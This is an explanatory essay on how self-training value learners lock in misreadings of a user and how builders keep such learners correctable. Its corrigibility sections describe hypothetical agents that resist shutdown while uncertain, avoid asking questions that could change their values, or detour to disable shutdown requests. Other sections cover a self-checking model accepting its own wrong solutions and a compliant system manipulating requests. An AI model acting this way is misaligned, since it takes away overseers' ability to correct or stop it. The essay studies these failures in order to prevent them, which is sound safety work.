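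A few more answers would make the recovery last. Once the learner leads by three in the right direction, its chance of permanent error is only about 0.1%, even if the direct questions stop. The same bias then protects the true belief, but it would also protect that belief after the user's preference changes, so a builder who relies on an occasional burst of questions should repeat it every few months.

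### How much an anchor must weigh against self-training

The dose is different for a model that trains on its own majority votes. Suppose it has two possible answers to a question about the user, and the majority answer is a misreading. Give the human answer a weight of *w* and the model's own vote a weight of 1 − w. With a penalty weight of β for moving away from the current model, one optimal update changes the log-odds of the misreading by

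(1 − w)/β − w/β = (1 − 2w)/β

The misreading therefore becomes less likely only if *w* is more than one half. With β = 1 and a weight of 0.4, the human answer slows the error's growth but doesn't stop it. With a weight of 0.6, a misreading that starts at 96% takes 16 rounds to fall to 50%, and after that the model's own votes help correct it. If the human answer replaces the pseudo-label completely, the same fall takes four rounds.

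Even a full replacement can fail, because many training methods learn only from differences between a model's attempts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If the model gives the misreading 96% of the time, all the attempts in a group of eight will usually give it. Every attempt then gets a reward of zero under the human label, so there is no difference to learn from. The builder can avoid this by training the model directly on the correct answer.

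The random walk has only one belief, so one direct answer updates it. Here, an anchor corrects only its own question unless learning carries over to others. If each correctly labelled question shifts the model's answer to a related question a tenth as much as its answer to the labelled one, more than ten of them could outweigh the model's own vote on a question without a human label. Carry-over is realistic, since the model trained by He and colleagues learned to solve mathematics problems that were not in its training data. But errors carry over too, so twenty other questions that the model misread because of the same busy week would reinforce the error.

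### Keeping real labels in the mix

Researchers who train language models on machine-written text face a similar question about how much real data they need. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) notes that repeated training on a model's own output can degrade its predictions, and that earlier experiments found this even when the training data kept a small share of the original real data. It therefore studies mixtures with fresh real data in every round. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), performance held up when synthetic data made up 10–20% of the mixture for one to three rounds. Most bootstrapped learners rely on synthetic data much more heavily, since they have far more pseudo-labels than real ones.

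*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that if the synthetic share of the data stays fixed, part of the error remains however large the dataset becomes. Synthetic data reduces random error but adds a bias that grows with the mismatch between the synthetic and real data. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that, in the setting it studies, keeping all the data from earlier rounds cannot improve performance from one round to the next.

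A small example shows why old pseudo-labels matter. Suppose a user wants 500-word answers and the assistant believes they want 200. In each round, 10% of the labels come from the user and 90% from the assistant, and the assistant learns their average.

- If the first model's pseudo-labels stay in use, the estimate rises to 230 words and stops there, however many labels the builder adds in the same proportion.
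- If each new model replaces all the pseudo-labels, the gap shrinks by a tenth every round and halves in seven rounds.
- If the builder adds new labels each round but keeps all the old ones, halving the gap takes more than 500 rounds.

So a small but steady supply of real labels can correct a numerical estimate, as long as the builder discards the old interpretations. The same 10% would not be enough for yes-or-no labels decided by majority, because majority voting rounds a 90% share of wrong labels up to 100%.

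### Choosing which cases to ask about

A builder who can pay for only a few labels has to choose which examples to label. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied this problem for models that train on their own majority votes. When they removed every wrong vote from the training data, performance stayed stable, which suggests that wrong votes cause most of the collapse in performance. They then developed a method called CARE, which uses true answers for 20% of the problems.

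CARE tries to spend its budget where a true answer would change training most. Training assigns each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The corrective advantage gap measures the distance between the advantages that the true answer would produce and those that the majority vote produces:

gap = ‖A(true answer) − A(majority vote)‖

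The gap is zero when the vote is right. Calculating it requires the true answer, so CARE trains two small networks to make predictions from the model's internal activations, the length of its answers and the way its votes divide. Each batch goes through four steps:

1. The first network estimates the chance that each majority vote is right. CARE keeps the most reliable votes as pseudo-labels, in most cases for a quarter of the problems, and gives less weight to those it is less sure of.
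2. The second network predicts the gap for the remaining problems, and CARE buys true answers where it is largest.
3. CARE drops all other problems, which make up more than half of the batch.
4. The new true answers help to train both networks for later batches.

The team trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six other sets. The table shows average accuracy.

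| Training labels | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, with 20% true answers chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Votes, with 20% true answers where votes were most divided | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| CARE, with 20% true answers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

On logic puzzles, the smallest model scored 21.0% with CARE, about the same as when trained on every true answer, and 3.6% with majority votes alone.

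Buying true answers at random, or where the model seemed least certain, did not prevent collapse. In a preliminary test, these strategies failed even when Wang and colleagues spent the whole budget on problems where the vote was wrong. They worked better when the model trained only on the true answers. If votes are wrong on 40% of problems, buying the answers to a random fifth of them all still leaves 32% of the labels wrong. A builder who adds anchors should therefore also remove doubtful pseudo-labels, since the ones that remain can undo the benefit.

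CARE gives the lowest priority to the misreadings that the model holds most firmly, which is a serious weakness for preventing lock-in. If all eight attempts agree on the wrong answer, they all earn the same reward as each other, whether the reward comes from the vote or from the true answer. Every advantage is then zero in both cases, and so is the gap. For a question with two possible answers, the gap is as large as it can be when the vote is wrong and divided, but it drops to zero when the vote is wrong and unanimous.

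This is a sensible way to save money on mathematics problems, since GRPO could not learn from a unanimous group anyway. For a value learner, part of the budget should go to cases chosen at random and to cases where the learner is very confident. If a misreading affects a tenth of cases, twenty questions about randomly chosen cases have an 88% chance of including at least one that it affects. Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and logic, with models of up to eight billion parameters, so we don't know how well their networks would predict errors about a person.

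### Checkers that don't need a person

For some tasks, a solution is much easier to check than to find. A compiler or proof checker works just as well when the model it checks improves, so He and colleagues consider such external checks a better long-term source of rewards than a model's own confidence.

They tested the idea on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Two small Qwen3 models trained on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt about whether the solution was correct, and its verdict was the reward. This worked much better than rewarding confidence. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, as the model found wrong solutions that its own check accepted. The verdicts later recovered, and the true success rate rose throughout.

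The result depended on how well the model could follow the checking instructions. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model started above 60% accuracy and finished above 80% with either of two checking prompts. The base version learned with only one of them.

The check in this experiment was not fully independent, because the same model wrote and judged the solutions. It still worked because adding a few numbers takes little skill, so the model's verdicts were good enough to correct its solutions. But judging whether a user would like an answer requires knowing what the user wants, which is what the learner got wrong. If the busy-week assistant checks its own two-line summary, it will apply the same belief about brevity and approve the summary.

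Mechanical checks can still cover parts of a preference. A program can confirm that an answer has fewer than 200 words or that a summary includes every deadline in the original. Once a user has said that deadlines matter, such a check is easy to run and does not depend on the learner's beliefs. But it can't show that the user cares about deadlines, or that a 200-word limit set in March still applies in June.

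He and colleagues also describe rewarding a model for predicting text that someone has already written. A value learner could use documents that the user wrote before they started using the assistant. These documents are anchors, but they show what the user does when writing, which may differ from what the user wants.

### Letting one learner correct another

Using a second learner as a substitute for human labels is an old idea. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, proposed co-training, which trains two classifiers on different views of the same case. To recognise certain kinds of university web page, one classifier used the words on the page and the other used the words in links to it. Each classifier's confident guesses about new pages became training data for the other.

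Blum and Mitchell proved that this can turn a weak first classifier into one that is as accurate as desired, using only unlabelled data, if the two views are independent given the true label. This means that once a page's type is known, its text gives no further information about its links. Under this condition, the only ways of labelling the pages that fit the data are the true one, its exact reverse, and the two that give every page the same label. A first classifier that leans slightly towards the truth is then enough to pick out the true one. They add that the strength of this result makes the condition look less plausible.

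Two views that aren't independent can agree for the same bad reason, like annotators who share a misreading. An assistant might use a person's emails as one view and their edits to reports as the other. If both come from the same busy week, haste affects both, and the edits will seem to confirm what the assistant misread in the emails.

In *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, Wang and Zhou (2017) guarantee improvement from the first round only if the two learners' initial disagreement exceeds one learner's error rate plus half of the other's. Two learners that are each wrong 20% of the time must therefore disagree on more than 30% of cases for the guarantee to hold. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 32%, just above that threshold.

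The learners also run out of disagreement, because they become more alike as they label more cases for each other. Eventually the process turns into ordinary self-training, and Wang and Zhou warn that continuing beyond this point can make both learners worse. They also describe later work that replaced independence with a weaker condition, but that work assumed that neither learner is ever "confident but wrong", which excludes misreadings.

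Later methods for image recognition tried to keep some of the benefit. In *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020), a teacher network labels images for a student network. After each step, the student is tested on human-labelled images, and the result is used to adjust the teacher. The paper illustrates this with 2,000 points in two crescent-shaped groups, only six of them labelled. Ordinary pseudo-labelling typically settled on a boundary that misclassified half of the points, including some of the labelled ones, while the new method found the right boundary much more often. The human labels serve as both a starting point and a continuing check on the pseudo-labels, but if they are misleading, the teacher learns to produce more labels like them.

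Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *CLS*, trained two networks with the same design from different random starts and had them exchange high-confidence labels. With 40 human labels for a ten-category task, accuracy reached 91.8%. A single network with the method's other improvements reached 90.2%, so the exchange added about 1.6 percentage points. The two networks' weights stayed far apart during training, but their labels became increasingly similar. A builder who compares only the weights could easily mistake the networks for two independent sources of labels.

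A second learner is therefore most useful early on, and as a source of questions for the user more than of labels.

### When the learner has influenced the person

Even a person's direct answers can stop being outside evidence if the learner changes what the person thinks. After a year of two-line summaries, a user may have come to expect them or forgotten what a good long one was like. Their answer will then partly reflect the assistant's original mistake.

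Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this on the scale of a population. Each of *n* users makes noisy observations of some unknown quantity and also consults one AI adviser. The adviser combines the users' stated beliefs, giving each a trust weight of λ₁. Each user combines their own observations with the adviser's belief, which has a trust weight of λ₂. The users treat the adviser as an independent source, although its belief contains their own earlier ones. Every trip around this loop counts old observations again, and multiplies the weight of the repetition by

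g = n × λ₁ × λ₂

If g is 0.9, an observation can gain at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten, times its proper weight. New observations eventually outweigh it, and beliefs converge to the truth. If g is 1.1, the weight of the earliest observations grows exponentially, and later observations can never catch up. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs then fail to reach the truth with probability 1. With 100 users, trust weights only slightly above 0.1 in each direction are enough to cause this failure. With a single user, the product of the two weights has to exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than its own evidence.

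The model shows what could happen if trust stays constant and nobody allows for the repetition. The paper points out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking works against lock-in. The model also assumes a fixed truth, which fits a factual question better than a preference, because a conversation may change a preference for good reasons.

The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, each holding an opinion on a contested topic from the forum r/ChangeMyView. In every round, another copy summarised all the opinions and presented the summary as the view of an authority, and the 100 copies then revised their own. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg moved from about the middle to about 0.9. The copies received no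 new evidence, so nothing could have corrected them. Language models told to trust an authority may also defer more easily than people do.

Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations from WildChat, a year-long record of people using ChatGPT models through a public website. They measured the variety of ideas in users' own messages, particularly about morality, politics and religion. On those topics, variety fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. At all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend in variety turned downwards.

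The turning points are suggestive because most other influences change gradually. But something else may have changed at the same time, including how people used the new version. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after the updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them. Messages can also become less varied without beliefs being locked in, and the data don't show whether any particular user changed their mind. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary and calls for randomised experiments.

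The possibility that an assistant may influence its user's preferences is enough to justify some easy precautions when building a value learner. The assistant can ask about important preferences before it has had time to shape them, and keep the dated answers. When it asks again, it should get the user's answer before showing its own guess. It can also give a long answer to a randomly chosen tenth of requests from the start, so that the user always has a recent example of what they would be giving up with short answers.

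## Making corrections count and undoing a misreading

When a user says the assistant's answers are too short, the assistant has to interpret that remark as it would any other evidence. The remark may reflect what the user wants, or only an unusual task or a bad mood. A learner that has misread someone can therefore misread that person's corrections too.

### How many corrections a confident learner needs

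Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that its user wants brief answers, and believes that each correction points to the user's true preference 70% of the time. Each request for more detail then multiplies the odds that the user wants brief answers by 3/7. Those odds start at 99 to 1 and fall to 1.4 to 1 after five corrections. The sixth lowers the probability to 38%, the first time it drops below half.

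Now suppose the assistant also gives 20% probability to this user's corrections being pure noise, equally likely to point either way. After n requests for more detail, the odds of brevity are

99 × (0.8 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.5ⁿ)

It now takes ten corrections to bring the belief below 50%. The first six mostly raise the probability that the corrections are noise, from 20% to 67%, while the belief in brevity falls only to 79%. The assistant has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but it started out so sure the user wanted brevity that an unreliable user seemed the more likely explanation.

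A more specific explanation for the corrections can block correction completely. Suppose that, instead of attributing them to noise, the assistant assigns a 20% chance that a user who prefers brevity would still ask for more detail 70% of the time, because some tasks need it. The corrections are equally likely under this explanation and under a real preference for detail, so the belief in brevity never falls below 95%, however many corrections arrive. Similarly, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that observing a single action cannot make the learner certain of the human's goal if the action is a best choice under two different goals, even when the human is perfectly rational. Users can help by choosing words that fit only one explanation, such as "from now on".

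A learner that keeps revising itself may also lose the ability to understand a correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that training for a narrow reward can remove concepts that seem unnecessary for earning it. Corrections that depend on those concepts then look like noise or isolated exceptions. For example, if the assistant no longer distinguished hurried tasks from unhurried ones, it could learn little from "I was only in a rush that week".

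### Whether uncertainty keeps a learner correctable

Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. One hope is that a value learner will be corrigible for as long as it is unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, put this idea into a simple model. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot cares only about the human's benefit but doesn't know U. If the human always stops harmful actions and allows good ones, the robot gains this much on average by waiting for the decision:

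E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The result is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action will turn out well or badly. Suppose the assistant could send a client a reply in the user's name. The reply is worth 10 points if it suits the user and −10 if it doesn't. If the assistant is 60% confident that it suits the user, sending it is worth 2 points on average, and asking a user who never errs is worth 6.

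Real users make mistakes, so suppose this one makes the wrong call 30% of the time. For an assistant with confidence p, sending the reply is worth 10(2p − 1) and asking is worth 10(p − 0.3), so it stops asking once p exceeds 70%. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the assistant stops deferring once it is more confident in its own judgment than in the user's. At 99% confidence, it expects 9.8 points from sending and 6.9 from asking, so it sends the reply.

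The guarantee fails when the robot's prior is wrong. The formula averages over the robot's own beliefs, so an assistant that has misread its user will calculate a gain of 9.8 from an action that actually loses 10. Self-training makes this worse because sharpening raises the learner's confidence without new evidence, which removes its reason to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the human is imperfect, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

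Learning gradually removes a robot's uncertainty about what a person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that decides in each round whether to follow a human's order. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but only the human knows them, and the human sometimes gives a bad order. A robot that uses a correct model to infer those preferences from the orders does better on average than one that always obeys, but only because it sometimes disobeys. In simulations, it obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

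The advantage can reverse if the model leaves out something the human cares about. Robots with such models obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than if they had simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the true model, but still learned to do as well as possible. Builders should therefore let the model represent hurry, task and audience, even if they aren't sure these matter.

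Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first several orders (ten in their simulation) and checks whether each would be the best choice under some preference it can represent. If too many orders fail, the robot keeps obeying. The test would miss the busy-week assistant's mistake, because a taste for brevity explains every short email.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) challenges the assumption that the learner's model is correct. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human values. In 10% of systems, a programmer's sign error turns the −50 into +54. The risky action then looks better than the safe one in both cases, so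 nothing the human says can change the system's choice. As a result, 5% of the time the system takes the risky action when it is actually worth −50. This reduces the average outcome by 2.5 points, which is more than the human can gain from all the other cases.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- Adding a shutdown button achieves nothing, because the faulty system sees no reason to obey it.
- Hard-coding obedience to the button works. The human orders the safe action and then a shutdown, and earns 0.9 points on average.
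- If the system can avoid the situation in which the button works, the average turns negative again.
- A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct system shut down, so it does nothing useful.
- A reward equal to whatever the system expects to lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the button has some cost.

A wrong prior could cause the same failures as the sign error. Carey also shows how a system could pass a prediction test like that of Milli and colleagues. If it treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, it will predict the human's choices perfectly and then always perform the bad one. An assistant with a single category for "short because hurried" and "short by preference" has this defect.

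Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a different objection in *Fully updated deference*. Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely to be right. If it pursues a compromise between them, it expects to achieve 50% of what is possible. If it lets people shut it down, it expects them to achieve 70% without it, so it prefers shutdown to the compromise. But if it avoids shutdown and observes people until it knows which goal is right, it expects to achieve 95%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

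If the AI's prior includes the right goal and its way of learning leads to that goal, the plan may turn out well. Otherwise the AI ends up pursuing a wrong goal and, by the same reasoning, resists changes to the prior that led to it. Making human behaviour uninformative would stop the AI from learning from it, but would also remove the AI's reason to think that people know better. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the comic example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. An assistant could likewise be unsure whether its user prefers answers of two lines or three, and never consider that the user might want a page.

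These results are consistent. A learner with a correct model has good reason to listen while it is uncertain and to listen less as it learns. The dispute is over whether anyone can supply a good enough model. If a bootstrapped learner has already misread its user, its beliefs are not good enough, so its builder can't rely on the learner's uncertainty alone.

### A learner with a reason not to ask

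Some learners have an incentive to avoid corrections altogether. In Stuart Armstrong's *Cake, or death!*, an agent assigns equal probability to two goals, making cakes and causing deaths. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one point if it is the right thing to produce. The agent can ask its programmer first without losing points.

If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points. If it asks, it will either make one cake, which it currently values at 0.5, or cause three deaths, which it values at 1.5. The average is 1, so it prefers not to ask. The same calculation applies to an assistant that could write either three short answers or one detailed answer in the time available.

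The agent wrongly judges its future actions by its present mixture of values, even though it would learn from the answer which values are right. If it judges each outcome by the values that would then be correct, asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2 points, and it asks.

A subtler version of the problem survives this repair. Suppose the agent can predict that the programmer will say "cake", but its design lets only the spoken answer change its values. Asking is then worth 1 point and staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. Armstrong's solution is to require that, for every action a and every possible goal,

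average P(goal is right) after a = P(goal is right) now

This requirement is the martingale property from the discussion of biased reading, applied to every action the agent might take, including doing nothing. An agent that meets it can't expect to push its values in a convenient direction. If the agent can predict the answer it will reach, it must already believe that answer.

Bootstrapped learners can easily violate this condition because they often score their own work. If the assistant's reward model favours short answers, it will score a question that might lead to long ones as a loss. Armstrong's *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* adds that a learner with interim values could ask selective questions to get the answers those values favour, and *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) treats the problem formally. The builder, rather than the learner, should therefore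 decide when to ask about important preferences and how to word the questions.

### Whether a nearly correct learner repairs itself

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, is more optimistic. In *Corrigibility*, a post from the same year, he argues that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more so, and compares this to a "broad basin of attraction". A learner with only a rough idea of what someone wants can still predict that the person would like that idea to improve, doesn't want to be deceived, and wants the machine to stop when they press the off button. It will therefore help find its own errors, and will design successors that do the same.

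His argument concerns agents that follow a person's present wishes, including the wish to stay in control. He is much less confident about agents that accept correction only because it serves long-term values they think they share with the person. A slight difference in values would turn such an agent into an adversary, and he expects CIRL to have this problem because any model of a person will be somewhat wrong. He calls the argument informal and accepts that learned corrigibility does not protect adequately when the learning is unreliable.

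Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the opposite in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that revises its values has only its current values to guide the revision, so small initial differences can grow into large ones. They compare this to human evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes, yet people who reflect on their values don't decide to spend their lives at sperm and egg donor clinics. Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish wrong beliefs from strange goals. An AI that keeps mispredicting experiments has a reason to improve, because accurate predictions serve almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake 300-metre cheesecakes will see no reason to change that goal, because the goal leads to the cheesecakes it wants.

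That distinction matters for a bootstrapped learner because its misreading can change from a belief into a goal. "This user likes short answers" begins as a belief, and an assistant that aims to please the user has good reason to check it. The reward model then gives short answers high scores, and training on those scores produces an assistant that writes short answers whether or not the user likes them. New evidence about the user can no longer change its behaviour unless someone also changes the reward. Christiano's argument fits the belief stage better, and Yudkowsky and Soares's fits the goal stage.

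Rabin and Schrag's biased reader suggests that the basin can exist but have limits. A learner whose misreading rate is below a certain threshold always recovers eventually, but one above it may never recover. Retraining can move a learner across that threshold. A small change to a learner's weights may also cause a large change in how it handles corrections, so a builder can't assume that a slightly modified learner is still below the threshold.

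Recent work has tried to narrow or avoid the dispute. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues, in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, that developers do not need to build systems whose long-term goals stay safe under extreme optimisation. This is more reassuring about takeover than about lock-in, because lock-in can happen even to a modest assistant that never resists anyone.

Steven Byrnes tries to rescue part of Christiano's programme in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, published in March 2026. He compares the agent to someone who takes pride in honesty because a person they admire values it. They have little desire to trick that person into approving of them, because they imagine the person's disapproval as soon as they think of the plan. Byrnes asks what happens when the agent's learned version of the human differs from the real one, but he doesn't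 have an answer yet. The busy-week assistant's imagined user already differs from the real user, because the imagined one approves of every two-line summary.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that the off-switch result assumes an agent that already tries to serve the human, and proposes a method that works for almost any goal. The agent gets the ability to refuse updates at no cost. Its reward for an action is then the value it predicts the action would have if it refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them:

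new reward = predicted value of the action with refusal + δ if the agent accepts

Suppose a robot can walk straight to a target, past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or first make a detour to disable such requests. Under its original goal, the direct route is worth 10 if the robot refuses to shut down and 6 if it accepts, and the detour is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the direct route is worth 10.1 if the robot accepts shutdown, and the detour is worth at most 9.1, so the robot takes the direct route and accepts. It also cares only about the immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its goal for the future.

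Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, an agent with the transformed goal accepts updates without losing performance, and reports success in small grid worlds and, using only prompts, with language models. The method does not discourage ways of blocking updates that carry no penalty for the agent, so the surrounding system has to penalize interference. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also avoids relying on learned human values, instead giving the agent a small, separate set of safety values. Both approaches are attractive for a value learner because accepting a correction no longer depends on the learner's opinion of the person who makes it.

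### Undoing the misreading

A correction changes only the learner's current belief, even when the learner fully accepts it. The old belief has usually left traces in notes, pseudo-labels and weights, which can bring it back. Once an audit or a user exposes a misreading, the builder can work through six steps.

The assistant should pause hard-to-reverse actions based on the suspect belief. It can keep drafting emails, but it should not send them, buy things or delete files. Automatic retraining should stop too, since it would spread the error further.

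**2. Tracing what came from the misreading** is possible when records link each inference to its source and raw evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes why this is necessary. A system repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to improve its score, but one label was reversed, so the agent seemed wrong when it correctly flagged missing tax clauses. The system then removed the tax-compliance rules from the instructions, and correcting the label would not have restored them.

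**3. Deleting the misreading.** For the busy-week assistant, this means deleting the note about brevity, the summaries that repeat it, and every pseudo-label that relied on it. Deleting a label doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it, so the builder should also return to a version from before the error and retrain. If the seed labels caused the misreading, that version is the base model. The builder can keep the deleted material in an archive that the learner cannot read, in case the correction turns out to be wrong.

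**4. Reinterpreting the raw evidence from a neutral start.** Suppose the log contains 50 short answers, of which 12 drew complaints and 38 met with silence. As in the earlier example, each silence multiplies the odds that the user wants brevity by 9/8, and each complaint halves them. Starting from even odds, the probability that the user wants brevity falls to 2%. Starting from the old 99% belief, it falls only to 68%, because the misread emails still outweigh everything that followed.

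A model that never trained on the deleted labels should reread the evidence. It will still need assumptions, because behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's values from their biases. The builder should write these assumptions down, including that emails from a rushed week are weak evidence of someone's taste, and check whether other reasonable assumptions change the result.

**5. Verify on fresh labels.** The builder repeats the earlier matched-pair test with short and detailed versions of ten new answers, and checks whether the learner predicted the user's choices. If passing requires at least eight correct predictions, a learner that only guesses would pass about 5% of the time, and one that is right on 85% of choices would pass 82% of the time. The corrections that exposed the problem should not count towards this test, because the learner has already seen them.

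**6. The learner should not be able to reduce the weight of corrections.** A fixed rule outside the model should record corrections and set their weight. In the opening example, the rule could treat every correction as 70% reliable and cap the learner's confidence at 99%, so that six consistent corrections would always bring the belief below 50%. Without the cap, a learner that had raised its confidence to 99.99% would need eleven.

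Commands to stop or undo should take effect immediately, whatever the learner believes. Carey recommends a small shutdown module with code that engineers can verify, in a system with no incentive to remove or ignore it. The module should keep working even when the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. For a personal assistant, the channel for these commands should also show the user what the assistant left out.

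### What the last step costs when the human is wrong

If the learner cannot weaken the user's corrections, mistaken corrections also take full effect. In the example of the client's email, if the user errs 30% of the time, asking for approval loses 3 points on average when the reply was right and saves 7 when it was wrong. When the stakes are equal, requiring approval helps only if the assistant's proposals are wrong more than 30% of the time.

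Requiring approval becomes worthwhile when an action could do far more harm than good. If the assistant's 99% confidence were accurate, the possible harm would have to be more than about 42 times the possible benefit. If audits showed that such confident beliefs were wrong 5% of the time, a ratio of about eight would be enough. The builder should use the audited error rate in this calculation, because the channel exists to check the learner's own confidence. Sending a contract would probably require approval, but choosing the length of a summary would not.

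Mistaken corrections can also come in groups. Six independent errors in a row would occur only 0.07% of the time, but a user having a bad afternoon could easily make six. A learner can therefore apply a correction to the current task immediately, but store it as a standing preference only if the user confirms it or repeats it on other days. This protects a correct picture of the user, but true corrections take longer to have their full effect.

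*Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* warns that a capable system that must do whatever people tell it has an incentive to manipulate what they ask for. The assistant should be free to disagree and explain why, but repeating the explanation until the user gives in can become pressure. A builder can limit it to one objection, after which it must comply. If the user was wrong, they will get worse answers until they notice, and the builder can use the archive from step 3 to restore what the assistant had correctly learned. Deleting an email or stopping a payment on a mistaken order may be irreversible, so the channel should make undoing easy but still require confirmation before a correction destroys anything.
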